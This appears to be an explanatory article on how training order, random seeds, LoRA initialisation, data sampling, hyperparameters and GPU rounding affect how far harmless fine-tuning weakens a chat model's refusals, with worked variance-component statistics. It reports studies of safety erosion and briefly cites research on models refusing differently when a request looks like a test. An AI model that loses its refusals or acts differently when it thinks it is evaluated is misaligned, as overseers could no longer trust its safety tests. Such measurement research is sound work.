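# How much of a fine-tuned model's safety is due to training order, random seed, data and hyperparameters

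## What can differ between two fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as a company's support conversations or medical questions with good answers. Most chat models have had safety training, which teaches them to refuse requests for help with crime, weapons or abuse. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, and it is hard to predict by how much. Two people who fine-tune the same model on the same examples with the same settings may end up with models that differ in how many harmful requests they fulfil.

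A *recipe* is the base model, dataset, training method and settings that the experimenter deliberately chooses. A recipe can be executed many times, and each complete execution is a *run*. A run produces one set of weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the model.

### How fine-tuning works, and why refusals suffer

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to any whole answer. Training adjusts the weights until the target answers become more probable. If θ stands for the weights of the original model, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that minimises

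Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the target answer. Nothing in this sum refers to safety. If the examples contain no harmful requests, refusals survive only so far as the change in the weights happens to leave them alone.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights. For each weight matrix W that it adapts, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 16 hold 131,072, less than one percent as many. LoRA therefore needs far fewer computing resources, and most of the experiments that repeat a recipe many times use it.

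The finding that harmless data can damage safety goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023, published at ICLR 2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on either Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. On a test of 330 harmful instructions, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the share of answers with the worst possible score from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly raised it somewhat less, to 23.9% and 12.1%.

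Newer models behave similarly. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models using only harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten points in 84 of them. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses when asked how to rob a bank. It begins a numbered plan after LoRA training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refuses after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems.

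Qi and colleagues had suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with training it to be harmless. Cao and colleagues tested the first idea. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier, to each original model's internal states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer, it kept a median of 38% of the original separation in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. So the models that refuse less still detect harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use geometry to reach a similar view, that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that turns recognition into refusal. Refusals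 can weaken without forgetting or malicious data, though Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change they measured causes the lost refusals.

### One run from start to finish

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used a recipe plain enough to follow step by step.

Two fine-tuning runs can differ first in *data sampling*, which is the choice of training examples from a larger pool. In one study, researchers used 14,624 examples from Dolly and drew a random subset of the larger Alpaca dataset to match that number. Another draw would have given the model different Alpaca examples.

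Next they loaded the model in a compressed form and attached pairs of LoRA matrices, A and B. Usually A starts with small random numbers and B with zeros, so their product BA is zero and the model at first behaves as it did without them. A's random starting values are the *initialisation*, and they influence the direction in which the adapter first moves. Full fine-tuning of a chat model normally adds no new weights and so has no initialisation to vary.

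Training then goes through the examples in batches, here of 64, which makes about 229 updates per epoch. In simplified form an update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g(Bₜ, θₜ),

where Bₜ is the current batch, g the gradient (the direction in which the error on that batch grows fastest) and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The gradient depends on the weights that earlier batches left behind, so the same examples in another order lead to another end point. The random order of a fixed set of examples is the *shuffle order*. It could well matter for safety, because the damage comes early: in the runs of Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after 25 of 200 steps. *Stage order* is another thing altogether, a deliberate sequence of training phases, such as safety data before or after other data. It belongs to the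 recipe.

Many recipes also include dropout, which uses another stream of random numbers to switch off a fraction of a layer's signals at each step so that the model does not rely too heavily on any of them.

The experimenter chooses the remaining settings, called *hyperparameters*, before training, and they can also affect the safety score. They include the learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁵ for Fraser and colleagues), the batch size, the LoRA rank and the number of epochs. Qi and colleagues found that a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally did more harm to Llama-2's refusals, while more epochs did not necessarily do more harm. Fraser and colleagues trained for five epochs and saved the weights after each. Those five checkpoints come from one run, so they share the same data, initialisation and early history.

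The last source of difference is the hardware. Computers round after every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because each result rounds back to 1000, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A graphics processor (GPU) computes many parts of a sum in parallel and can combine them in a different order each time the program runs. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual of the most common training library, warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results. Three of the library's four methods for computing attention, a core operation of these models, are nondeterministic by default in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Different types of GPU may also use different routines for the same multiplication, as *Accelerating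 the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains.

Such differences begin in the last digits, but training can amplify them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes work by Summers and Dinneen showing that changing a single bit of the starting weights can produce a very different final model.

Most of this list is older than chat models. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied data sampling, initialisation, dropout and the order of examples one at a time, training 200 times for each. They then trained 200 more times with every seed fixed to measure the remaining numerical noise. They also counted the choice of hyperparameters as a source of random variation, because the search for good values is partly random.

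### What "the seed" sets

A random number generator computes a long sequence of numbers from one starting number, the *seed*. The same seed gives the same sequence. Papers often report repeating an experiment "with three seeds" without explaining what the seeds changed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) identifies batch order and initialisation as the two main ways a seed affects a fine-tuned model. The code determines which of these the seed changes.

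A training script typically has several random number generators, and each has to be seeded separately. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) seeds three of them, PyTorch's, NumPy's and Python's, with 42. The code for *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) applied the seed to the generator for initialisation and dropout but not to the one that shuffles the data. The three seeded runs in each comparison therefore saw the same batches in the same order, and the published standard deviations don't include variation from shuffle order.

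The random seed controls different things in different projects. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the seed for post-training, the stage that includes safety training, sets only the order of the examples. In *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), a single seed sets the data split, the shuffle, the batch order and dropout, so changing the seed also changes the training data.

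Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a widely used training program, uses a seed of 42 by default, and its data sampler uses the same seed unless the user sets a separate one. *Trainer* sets the seed when training begins, so an adapter attached earlier may already have random values that the seed did not determine. For this reason, Hugging Face advises users to let *Trainer* create any model with randomly initialised parts. Some experimenters fix no seed at all. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, had one run per condition with an unrecorded LoRA initialisation, so it has no estimate of how much a second run would have differed.

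A "standard deviation over seeds" may therefore measure the effect of initialisation in one paper, shuffle order in another and a mixture in a third. Fixing the seeds does not remove variation caused by the hardware unless the experimenter also forces deterministic operations, which are often slower.

### From weights to a harmfulness rate

A run ends in a set of weights, and a safety test has to turn those into a number. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories. The model answers every request. A *judge*, a model or person who labels each response as safe or unsafe, then decides whether the answer gives substantial help; here the judge was a small language model that the benchmark's makers had trained on 2,640 responses with human labels. The *harmfulness rate* is the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfils, according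 to the judge:

harmfulness rate = (number of requests fulfilled) / (number of requests).

Each request on this test is worth 0.23 of a percentage point, and a difference of four points amounts to about 18 requests.

Definitions differ enough between papers that their rates are hard to compare. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the fives, so moderately harmful answers did not raise their rate. Cao and colleagues used a separate label for deflections, such as a lecture instead of the requested help.

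The same set of weights can get different scores when tested more than once, and this variation is called *measurement noise*. Some of it arises because a chat model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. The judge adds noise too, since it can label the same borderline answer differently each time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, five times at each temperature. At temperature 1, the label changed at least once for 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 0, it still changed for 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to the hardware and the judge. The overall harmfulness rate varies less than this because changes in opposite directions partly cancel.

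### Five runs and a gap of four points

Suppose that five runs of one recipe, differing only in the seed, give harmfulness rates of 16%, 19%, 19%, 23% and 23% (invented numbers). Their mean is 20%. The distances from the mean are −4, −1, −1, 3 and 3 points, and their squares add up to 36. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives the *variance*, 9. We divide by four instead of five because the mean comes from the same five numbers, which makes the distances slightly too small. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, 3 points, and describes how far a typical run lies from the mean. The variance is harder to interpret because it is in squared points, but it is useful because the variances of independent sources add up, unlike standard deviations.

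Measurement noise could account for some of this spread. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for the standard error of a score, √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 1.9 points for a rate of 20% on 440 requests. The formula covers randomness both in the model's answers and in which questions the test contains. Runs tested on the same 440 requests share the second source of randomness, so the measurement noise of a single model should be below 1.9 points. That is too large to ignore but probably too small to explain all of the spread in this example.

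The difference between two independent runs varies more than either run does. Its variance is 9 + 9 = 18, so its standard deviation is about 4.2 points. A four-point gap between two runs of this recipe would not be unusual. The invented figures are plausible, since the three seeds of one recipe differed by a median of five points in the experiments of Cao and colleagues.

Now suppose that the second run used another dataset, or a new method meant to protect refusals, and scored four points lower. That change may not have caused the drop, because the random seed can also affect scores. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, a competition entry, reports an example from a task unrelated to refusals. With seed 42, the results improved steadily as the training set grew, by 14 test items out of 1,000. When the team retrained at every size with three new seeds, using the same examples in each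 training set, the average scores were flat to within one item.

A four-point difference between two runs could come from the recipe, the examples drawn, the starting values of the adapter, the shuffle order, dropout, rounding on the GPU or the test. Separating these sources requires an experiment that varies them individually and in combination. Two runs are too few for this, and even fifty are not enough if every new seed changes several sources at once.

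## Dividing the variance with a factorial design and a random-effects model

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed set both the starting values of the LoRA adapter and the order of the training examples. The spread between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected from a test of 1,000 items, which was enough to cast doubt on differences the project had already reported. More runs of the same kind could not have shown how much of the spread came from initialisation and how much from order, because the two always changed together.

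A *factorial design* gives each source of variance its own seed and combines the seeds systematically. Statisticians have used such designs since Ronald Fisher's work in the early twentieth century, and their vocabulary applies to fine-tuning with little change.

### Factors, levels and effects

A *factor* is something that an experiment varies, and its *levels* are the values it takes. Shuffle order is a factor, and five particular orders are five of its levels. Two factors are *crossed* when every level of one is combined with every level of the other, so crossing five orders with five initialisations takes 25 runs. A factor is *nested* in another when each of its levels occurs within only one level of the other. *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data* (Camacho, Ezenarro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cancer study in which patients are nested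 in two groups, those who respond to treatment and those who do not, because each patient belongs to only one group. Repeated safety tests are likewise nested in runs, because the second test of one run does not correspond to the second test of another.

A factor has a *fixed effect* when its specific levels are of interest, as when someone compares two learning rates to see which is safer. It has a *random effect* when its levels are a sample from a larger population. For example, five shuffle orders are a tiny sample of the possible orders, and the goal is to estimate the variance across all possible orders rather than to compare those five. A model with both kinds of effect is a *mixed model*.

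An *interaction* is the part of an outcome that depends on the combination of levels, beyond the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that changing the order raises the harmfulness rate from 16% to 20% with one initialisation. If the same change raises it from 19% to 23% with another initialisation, the two effects add up. If the rate instead falls from 19% to 17%, the effect of the order depends on the initialisation, so the two factors interact.

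### The model and its estimates

For shuffle order i, initialisation j and repeated evaluation k, the model is

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + Oᵢ + Iⱼ + (OI)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ.

Here y is the harmfulness rate from one safety test and μ is the mean for the recipe. Oᵢ is the effect of the order, Iⱼ is the effect of the initialisation, and (OI)ᵢⱼ is their interaction. eᵢⱼₖ is the measurement noise, which varies between repeated tests of the same weights. The random-effects model treats all four terms as independent random draws with mean zero. Their variances, V(O), V(I), V(OI) and V(e), are the *variance components*, and they add up to the variance of a single score from a new run.

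Nobody can observe the components directly, but averages of the scores depend on them in a known way. Suppose there are a orders, b initialisations and n evaluations of each run. The average score of one order contains that order's effect in full, an average of b interaction terms and an average of bn noise terms. It also contains the average effect of the initialisations. But that part is the same for every order, because every order met the same initialisations, and so it drops out when we compare the orders. The averages therefore vary from order to order with variance

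V(O) + V(OI)/b + V(e)/(bn).

The *mean square* for order is the sample variance of these averages multiplied by bn. Its average over many repetitions of the experiment, the *expected mean square*, is V(e) + nV(OI) + bnV(O). The same formulas apply to initialisation, with a in place of b and V(I) in place of V(O). For the interaction, we take the average score of each combination, subtract the part predicted by the separate effects of order and initialisation, and compute a mean square from what remains. Its expected value is V(e) + nV(OI). The variance between repeated evaluations of the same run, averaged over all runs, estimates V(e) alone.

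Solving these equations from the simplest upwards gives the estimates:

- V(e) = MS(evaluation)
- V(OI) = [MS(interaction) − MS(evaluation)] / n
- V(O) = [MS(order) − MS(interaction)] / (bn)
- V(I) = [MS(initialisation) − MS(interaction)] / (an)

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) applied the same formulas to small game-playing agents, with training seeds and test maps as the crossed factors. The method comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for test scores and ratings.

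This hypothetical example combines each of five training orders with each of five initialisations, which gives 25 runs. The model from each run is tested for safety twice. Mean squares and variance components are in squared percentage points.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 4 | 45 | V(e) + 2V(OI) + 10V(O) | (45 − 5)/10 = 4 |
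| Initialisation | 4 | 15 | V(e) + 2V(OI) + 10V(I) | (15 − 5)/10 = 1 |
| Interaction | 16 | 5 | V(e) + 2V(OI) | (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5 |
| Evaluation | 25 | 4 | V(e) | 4 |

The total variance is 9.5, so a single score has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. Training contributes 5.5 of the total, and measurement noise from the safety test contributes the other 4. Training order and measurement noise each account for 42% of the total, initialisation for 11%, and the interaction between order and initialisation for 5%.

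Some papers instead divide the total sum of squares, to which each source contributes its mean square multiplied by its degrees of freedom. This gives different percentages. Here the interaction would get 80 of 420, or 19%, although most of its mean square is measurement noise.

### What five levels can establish

These estimates look more precise than they are. For five normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate. The interval narrows to 0.69–1.83 times the estimate with ten scores and 0.76–1.46 times with twenty.

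The mean square for order is also calculated from only five orders, so its expected value could plausibly lie anywhere between 16 and 372. If we treat the interaction's mean square as exactly known, the component for order could be between 1.1 and 37, and the component for initialisation between almost zero and 12. The example doesn't establish that order matters more than initialisation, because if the two components were equal, the mean square for order would still be at least three times the one for initialisation in about 16% of such experiments. More evaluations of the same 25 runs would hardly help, because the experiment would still contain only five orders.

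### When runs share a source

Suppose an experimenter trains five runs with different initialisations but the same shuffle order, and tests each once. The scores vary because of initialisation, interaction and measurement noise, with a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 4 = 5.5. Dividing by five and taking the square root suggests a standard error of 1.05 points for the mean.

However, all five runs use the same order, so averaging them cannot reduce its effect. As an estimate for the recipe in general, the mean has a variance of 4 + 5.5/5 = 5.1 and a true standard error of 2.26 points. If the order had also changed in every run, the variance would have been 9.5/5 = 1.9 and the standard error 1.38. Sharing an order therefore makes the mean less precise, even though it appears more precise. The experimenter cannot detect this from the five scores, because they don't show the variance due to order.

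Bouthillier and colleagues express the same problem through the correlation ρ between runs that share something. The variance of a mean of k runs is

σ²/k + [(k − 1)/k] ρσ².

In the example, σ² is 9.5 and ρ is 4/9.5, or 0.42, which again gives 5.1 for five runs. As k grows, the first term shrinks but the second approaches 4, so averaging an unlimited number of runs with one shared order is only about as precise as averaging 2.4 fully independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues saw the same effect in real training. When they varied only the initialisation, 100 runs were equivalent to no more than two independent repetitions of the whole procedure, including the hyperparameter search. When they varied everything except that search, 100 runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 repetitions, depending on the task.

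*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* used the same shuffle order for all three seeds and correctly describes its standard deviations as a lower bound, but readers cannot tell how much higher the true values are. The proposed fix is one line of code that resets all the random generators immediately before training starts.

Runs in a crossed design also share sources of variance. In the constructed experiment, the mean of all 50 scores has a standard error of 1.05 points because the 25 runs contain only five orders and five initialisations. If each run had its own order and initialisation, and was still tested twice, the standard error would be 0.55 points. A crossed design is therefore good for finding out where the variance comes from, but inefficient for estimating a recipe's average safety.

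### How many runs a comparison needs

With n independent runs of each of two recipes, the difference between their means has a variance of 2σ²/n. A test at the usual 5% level detects a difference that exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To succeed 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/difference)² ≈ 15.7 (σ/difference)².

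With a variance of 9.5 and a true gap of 3 points, each recipe needs 17 runs. It needs 6 for a gap of 5 points and 150 for a gap of 1 point. Averaging ten tests of each run reduces the measurement variance from 4 to 0.4, which lowers the number of runs needed for a 3-point gap from 17 to 11. More testing could save only one more run per recipe, because it doesn't reduce the training variance.

The formula needs a value for σ, and small experiments estimate it poorly. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds and compared its error rates across demographic groups. The ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among ethnic groups had a standard deviation of 0.278 between seeds. With that standard deviation, detecting a true difference of 0.5 in the ratio would take five seeds per system. But six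 runs give a wide 95% interval for the standard deviation, and the number of seeds needed ranges from 2 to 30 across that interval. Ginjala and colleagues call their numbers accurate only to an order of magnitude.

### Pairing runs by seed

Experimenters can often reduce the number of runs needed to compare two recipes by using the same seeds for both. Suppose a score is the sum of a recipe effect, a seed effect, an interaction between the two and measurement noise. Subtracting one recipe's score from the other's for the same seed removes the seed effect. For example, if an initialisation lowers both models' safety scores by 2 points, the difference between the scores doesn't change. The interaction remains because it is the part of the seed's influence that differs between the recipes.

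Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that pairing two recipes' runs by seed lowers the variance of the estimated difference by 2/n times the covariance between their scores, where n is the number of pairs. If the two recipes' scores have the same variance, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation across seeds. Sharma compared tax policies learned with and without a basic income in a simulated economy, using 22 seeds, and found correlations from 0.68 to 0.99. The basic income reduced a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a paired 95% interval for the change of −0.052 to −0.027. Ignoring the pairing widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero and so leaves the direction of the change uncertain.

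Fine-tuning may not produce such high correlations. In the constructed example, if the 5.5 of training variance were entirely a seed effect common to both recipes, seven pairs would be enough to detect the 3-point gap. If half of it were an interaction between seed and recipe, it would take 12 pairs, and if all of it were, 17. A negative correlation would make pairing worse than using independent seeds.

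The same seed number also has to produce the same random choices in each run. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a study of optimisers, uses the same initialisation, data order and dropout masks in both arms of each comparison. Runs that share a seed number may have little else in common if their datasets or LoRA ranks differ. The same seed arranges different examples in different datasets, so the runs cannot meaningfully share a shuffle order, and LoRA adapters of different rank start from different matrices.

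The choice of outcome also affects how many seeds a study needs. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of agent on the same 30 seeds and tested every saved agent three more times. About ten paired seeds would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. Detecting the same gap in a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would take about a hundred paired seeds, because 76% of that verdict's variance between runs was evaluation noise.

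### One run in each cell

The constructed experiment trains each combination of order and initialisation once and evaluates the resulting weights twice. The two evaluations therefore don't measure how much results would vary if the same training were repeated. On a GPU, repeating training with identical seeds can produce different weights. This rerun noise affects each of the 25 runs separately, as the interaction does, so the component of 0.5 contains both.

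If each combination of order and initialisation is trained only once, no analysis can separate the interaction between order and initialisation from the variation between identical reruns. The experimenter has to train at least some combinations twice with identical seeds. Repeating all 25 takes 50 runs and adds one term to the model, a rerun effect nested in each combination. If each combination is trained only once and tested only once, measurement noise can't be separated from the other two sources either.

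Ginjala and colleagues used this simplest kind of design, crossing three seeds with three degrees of audio compression and doing one run for each of the nine combinations. On their main fairness measure, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the sum of squares and compression for 8.3%. They point out that the remaining 6.4% could be interaction, rerun noise or both. The seed's share is large in any of these cases, but a claim that compression affects all seeds alike would require the remainder to be rerun noise alone.

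It takes less compute to vary one source at a time while holding the others fixed. *The FID Lottery* (2026) did this with an image generator, using a standard score of image quality. The standard deviation was 0.294 when only the initialisation changed, 0.221 when only the data order changed, and 0.336 when only the random noise added during training changed. Squaring and adding these gives a variance of 0.248, but changing all three together gave a variance of only 0.192.

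Interactions can produce such an excess. The variance from changing only the initialisation includes its interaction with the one data order in use, and the variance from changing only the data order includes the same kind of interaction, so the sum counts it twice. Chance may also explain some of the excess, since all these variances are estimates. In the same study, scores from 24 training runs with all seeds fixed had a standard deviation of 0.047, so rerun noise was a minor source of variation.

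*GSLM2* (2026) estimates the encoder's share of the variance by subtraction. Its speech models consist of an encoder and a language model trained on the encoder's output. Eight repetitions with fixed seeds measured the residual noise. Subtracting this from the observed variance left 67% to 98% of the total for the encoder, depending on the test. The calculation assumes that the encoder and the language model do not interact appreciably. If they do, and the encoder varies while the language model's seed stays fixed, the encoder's share includes the interaction.

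### Adding data samples and hyperparameters

When an experiment also draws several training sets from a larger pool, shuffle order becomes nested in the data sample, because an order of one set of examples is not an order of another. For data sample d and order i within it, a simple model is

y = μ + D(d) + O(i within d) + e.

Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) used this design for translation in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*. They drew ten subsets of 100 or 500 sentence pairs and fine-tuned on each with ten seeds, after checking that every seed shuffled the data differently. Across three models and three language pairs, order accounted for 53% to 94% of the variance in translation quality. That share includes the effects of anything else that changed with the seed.

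These percentages understate order's share of the variance. The average of ten runs on one subset still contains a tenth of the order variance, which the calculation counts as variance between subsets. Correcting for this changes a share s to s/(1 − s/10), so 53% rises to 56% and 81% to 88%. If the subsets made no difference, the uncorrected share for order would be about 10/11, or 91%. Three of the eighteen published shares are higher than that, which makes the corrected estimate of the variance between subsets negative in those cases.

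Hyperparameters usually enter as fixed effects, because the experimenter chooses their values and wants to compare them. Their interactions with the random sources are still random. If learning rate and shuffle order interact strongly, the learning rate that is safer with one order may be less safe with another. Treating a hyperparameter as random makes sense when the question is how much results vary over a range of settings. The variance component then depends on that range, and a wider search produces a larger component.

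The number of runs multiplies quickly. Three learning rates, five data samples, five orders within each sample and five initialisations already take 375 runs. A *Latin square* reduces the number for three factors with equally many levels. With three orders, three initialisations and three dropout seeds A, B and C, it looks like this:

| | Initialisation 1 | Initialisation 2 | Initialisation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
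| Order 1 | A | B | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A |
| Order 3 | C | A | B |

Each dropout seed occurs once in every row and once in every column, so the design needs nine runs instead of 27. With five levels per factor, it needs 25 instead of 125.

The standard analysis assumes no interactions. If the factors are random and their interactions behave like independent draws, violating this assumption does limited harm. The interactions add equally to all the mean squares, including the residual, which makes the estimates of the main components less precise but doesn't bias them. The square still cannot measure the interactions. The risk is greater with fixed factors. For example, if the rows are learning rates and the columns are batch sizes, some interactions between the two can look like an effect of the third factor.

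*Fractional factorial* designs make a similar trade for choices that are either on or off. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) trained small language models from scratch with five optional design changes, using 16 of the 32 possible combinations and two seeds for each. With these 16 combinations, the measured effect of any one change also includes the interaction of the other four, and the measured interaction of any two includes that of the other three. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. More seeds make each combined estimate more precise but cannot separate the effects within it.

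A single seed would also have given only 16 results, too few to estimate the noise in a statistical model with 16 coefficients. Sengupta first estimated the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most were zero, and got a standard deviation between runs of 0.020 in the models' loss. Repeating the runs with a second seed gave 0.0036, less than a fifth as much, and several interactions that had looked like noise appeared again.

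### Fitting the model by likelihood

Real experiments often have unequal numbers of runs per combination because a run crashes or some combinations get extra seeds. The formulas based on mean squares then become awkward, and most researchers use *restricted maximum likelihood*, or REML. Maximum likelihood chooses the variances that make the observed scores most probable, but it doesn't account for having estimated the means from the same scores, so its variance estimates are too small. REML avoids this by using only the part of the data that does not depend on the means. For the five invented harmfulness rates earlier, maximum likelihood gives a variance of 7.2, while REML gives 9.

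Camacho and colleagues point out that REML and the mean squares give the same variance estimates when the data are balanced. REML is better for unbalanced data and for confidence intervals.

The two can differ when an estimate falls below zero. If the interaction's mean square had been 3 instead of 5, its component would have been (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5. A variance can't be negative, but an unbiased estimate of a small variance sometimes is. Reveron-Fonseca reports such estimates as zero, and REML software normally stops at zero as well. A reported zero means the experiment did not detect a component, which is weaker than evidence that none exists. Setting negative estimates to zero also raises the average estimate over many experiments. A strongly negative estimate can be a sign that the random-effects model is wrong.

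A further problem is that harmfulness rates are averages of yes-or-no labels. Near 0% or 100% there is little room for variation, so effects measured in percentage points cannot simply add up. A *logistic mixed model* works with the individual labels instead. If p is the probability that a run of recipe r fulfils request m, then

log[p/(1 − p)] = μ + Rᵣ + Oᵢ + Iⱼ + (OI)ᵢⱼ + Pₘ.

The left side is the log-odds. A seed effect of 0.3 on this scale raises a rate of 20% to about 25%, but a rate of 2% only to 2.7%. Rᵣ is the fixed effect of the recipe, and Pₘ is a random effect for the prompt. Every run answers the same prompts, so prompts are crossed with runs. The model can also include an interaction between run and prompt, to capture cases such as a run that starts complying with fraud requests but still refuses questions about weapons. Separating that interaction from the randomness of single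 answers requires several answers from each run to each prompt.

Researchers already use random-effects models to evaluate finished systems. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) uses crossed random effects for participants and for the statements put to the models. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses random effects for prompts to study whether models refuse more often when a request looks like part of a test. Its main test of whether post-training changes this effect on refusals reached only p = 0.050, which the paper attributes to having just 20 prompts. Having too few prompts limits conclusions about prompts in general, and the same is true of training orders. If two recipes are compared on the same prompts and the claim concerns only those prompts, the prompts' average difficulty cancels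 out.

Logistic random-effects models are harder to fit than linear ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used REML for continuous scores but needed an approximate Bayesian method for yes-or-no outcomes, with participants and questions as random effects. It treated every warning from the fitting software as an error and had simpler models ready in case a fit failed.

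### Mixed models in machine learning

*DECoVaC* (Boquet, Delisle and colleagues, 2019) studied three image classifiers that learn new categories from a few examples. It combined each classifier with two optimisers, ten seeds and 15 randomly drawn hyperparameter configurations, and ran every combination ten times, for 9,000 runs. Its mixed model had a fixed effect for each experiment and random effects for seed and configuration.

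Hyperparameters contributed 0.00179 to the variance in accuracy, seeds 0.00003 and the residual 0.00043. Hyperparameters therefore accounted for 79% of the random variation and seeds for 1.4%. The corresponding standard deviations were 4.2 and 0.6 percentage points. Both effects were statistically significant. The hyperparameter ranges help explain the difference, since the learning rate of one classifier varied by a factor of a thousand.

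Boquet and colleagues also found no significant difference between reruns with identical settings and concluded that reruns were stable. But they compared averages, which can agree even when individual reruns differ. Their model has no interaction between seed and configuration, so the residual contains any such interaction as well as rerun noise. The residual standard deviation is 2.1 points, well above that for seeds.

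Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, used mixed models to re-examine a published improvement from BART+R3F. This method fine-tunes a language model to summarise text and penalises it, with strength λ, for moving too far from its original state. They fitted one mixed model in which the old and new methods had the same mean score and another in which the means could differ, both with a random effect for each test item. Comparing the two models' likelihoods shows whether the methods differ by more than chance would explain.

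With the best settings for each method, the new one scored slightly but significantly higher on news articles, 44.41 to 44.09 on Rouge-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Hagmann and colleagues then included every combination of the three values of λ and two types of noise listed in the original paper, each with five new seeds, for a total of 30 runs. This time the old method scored higher, 44.15 to 42.21. The improvement depended on finding the right λ, although the method was meant to make fine-tuning less sensitive to such choices.

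The hyperparameter λ accounted for 8% to 28% of the variance, depending on the version of Rouge, and the seed for less than 1%. On a second dataset, of Reddit posts, the hyperparameters contributed almost nothing, so the estimated variance components apply only to a particular combination of method and data.

The small percentage for the seed understates its effect on a test-set score, because the total variance includes large differences between individual articles, which average out over a test set. With Rouge-1 measured from 0 to 1, the seed's variance component was 0.00012. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 Rouge points, more than three times the 0.32-point margin between the best versions of the two methods.

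## Harmless fine-tuning repeated with five seeds, and the noise of the safety test

Differences between seeds matter most if they are large compared with the damage from fine-tuning and with the noise of the safety test. Fraser and colleagues collected data on all three. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca, using versions of both datasets without safety-related questions. They trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset with five different seeds and saved the weights after each of five epochs, which gave 100 checkpoints. A control experiment added another 50.

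The checkpoints then responded to the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. The models in the main experiment did so at temperature 0 and again at 0.7.

The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If the experiments used those versions, the models had less safety training to lose than a normal chat model.

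### Every recipe did damage

Harmfulness rose substantially above the original model's level in all four recipes. After the first epoch, it kept rising or stayed at the higher level. In earlier papers, Qi and colleagues saw a small decrease between one epoch and five, while another group saw a general increase.

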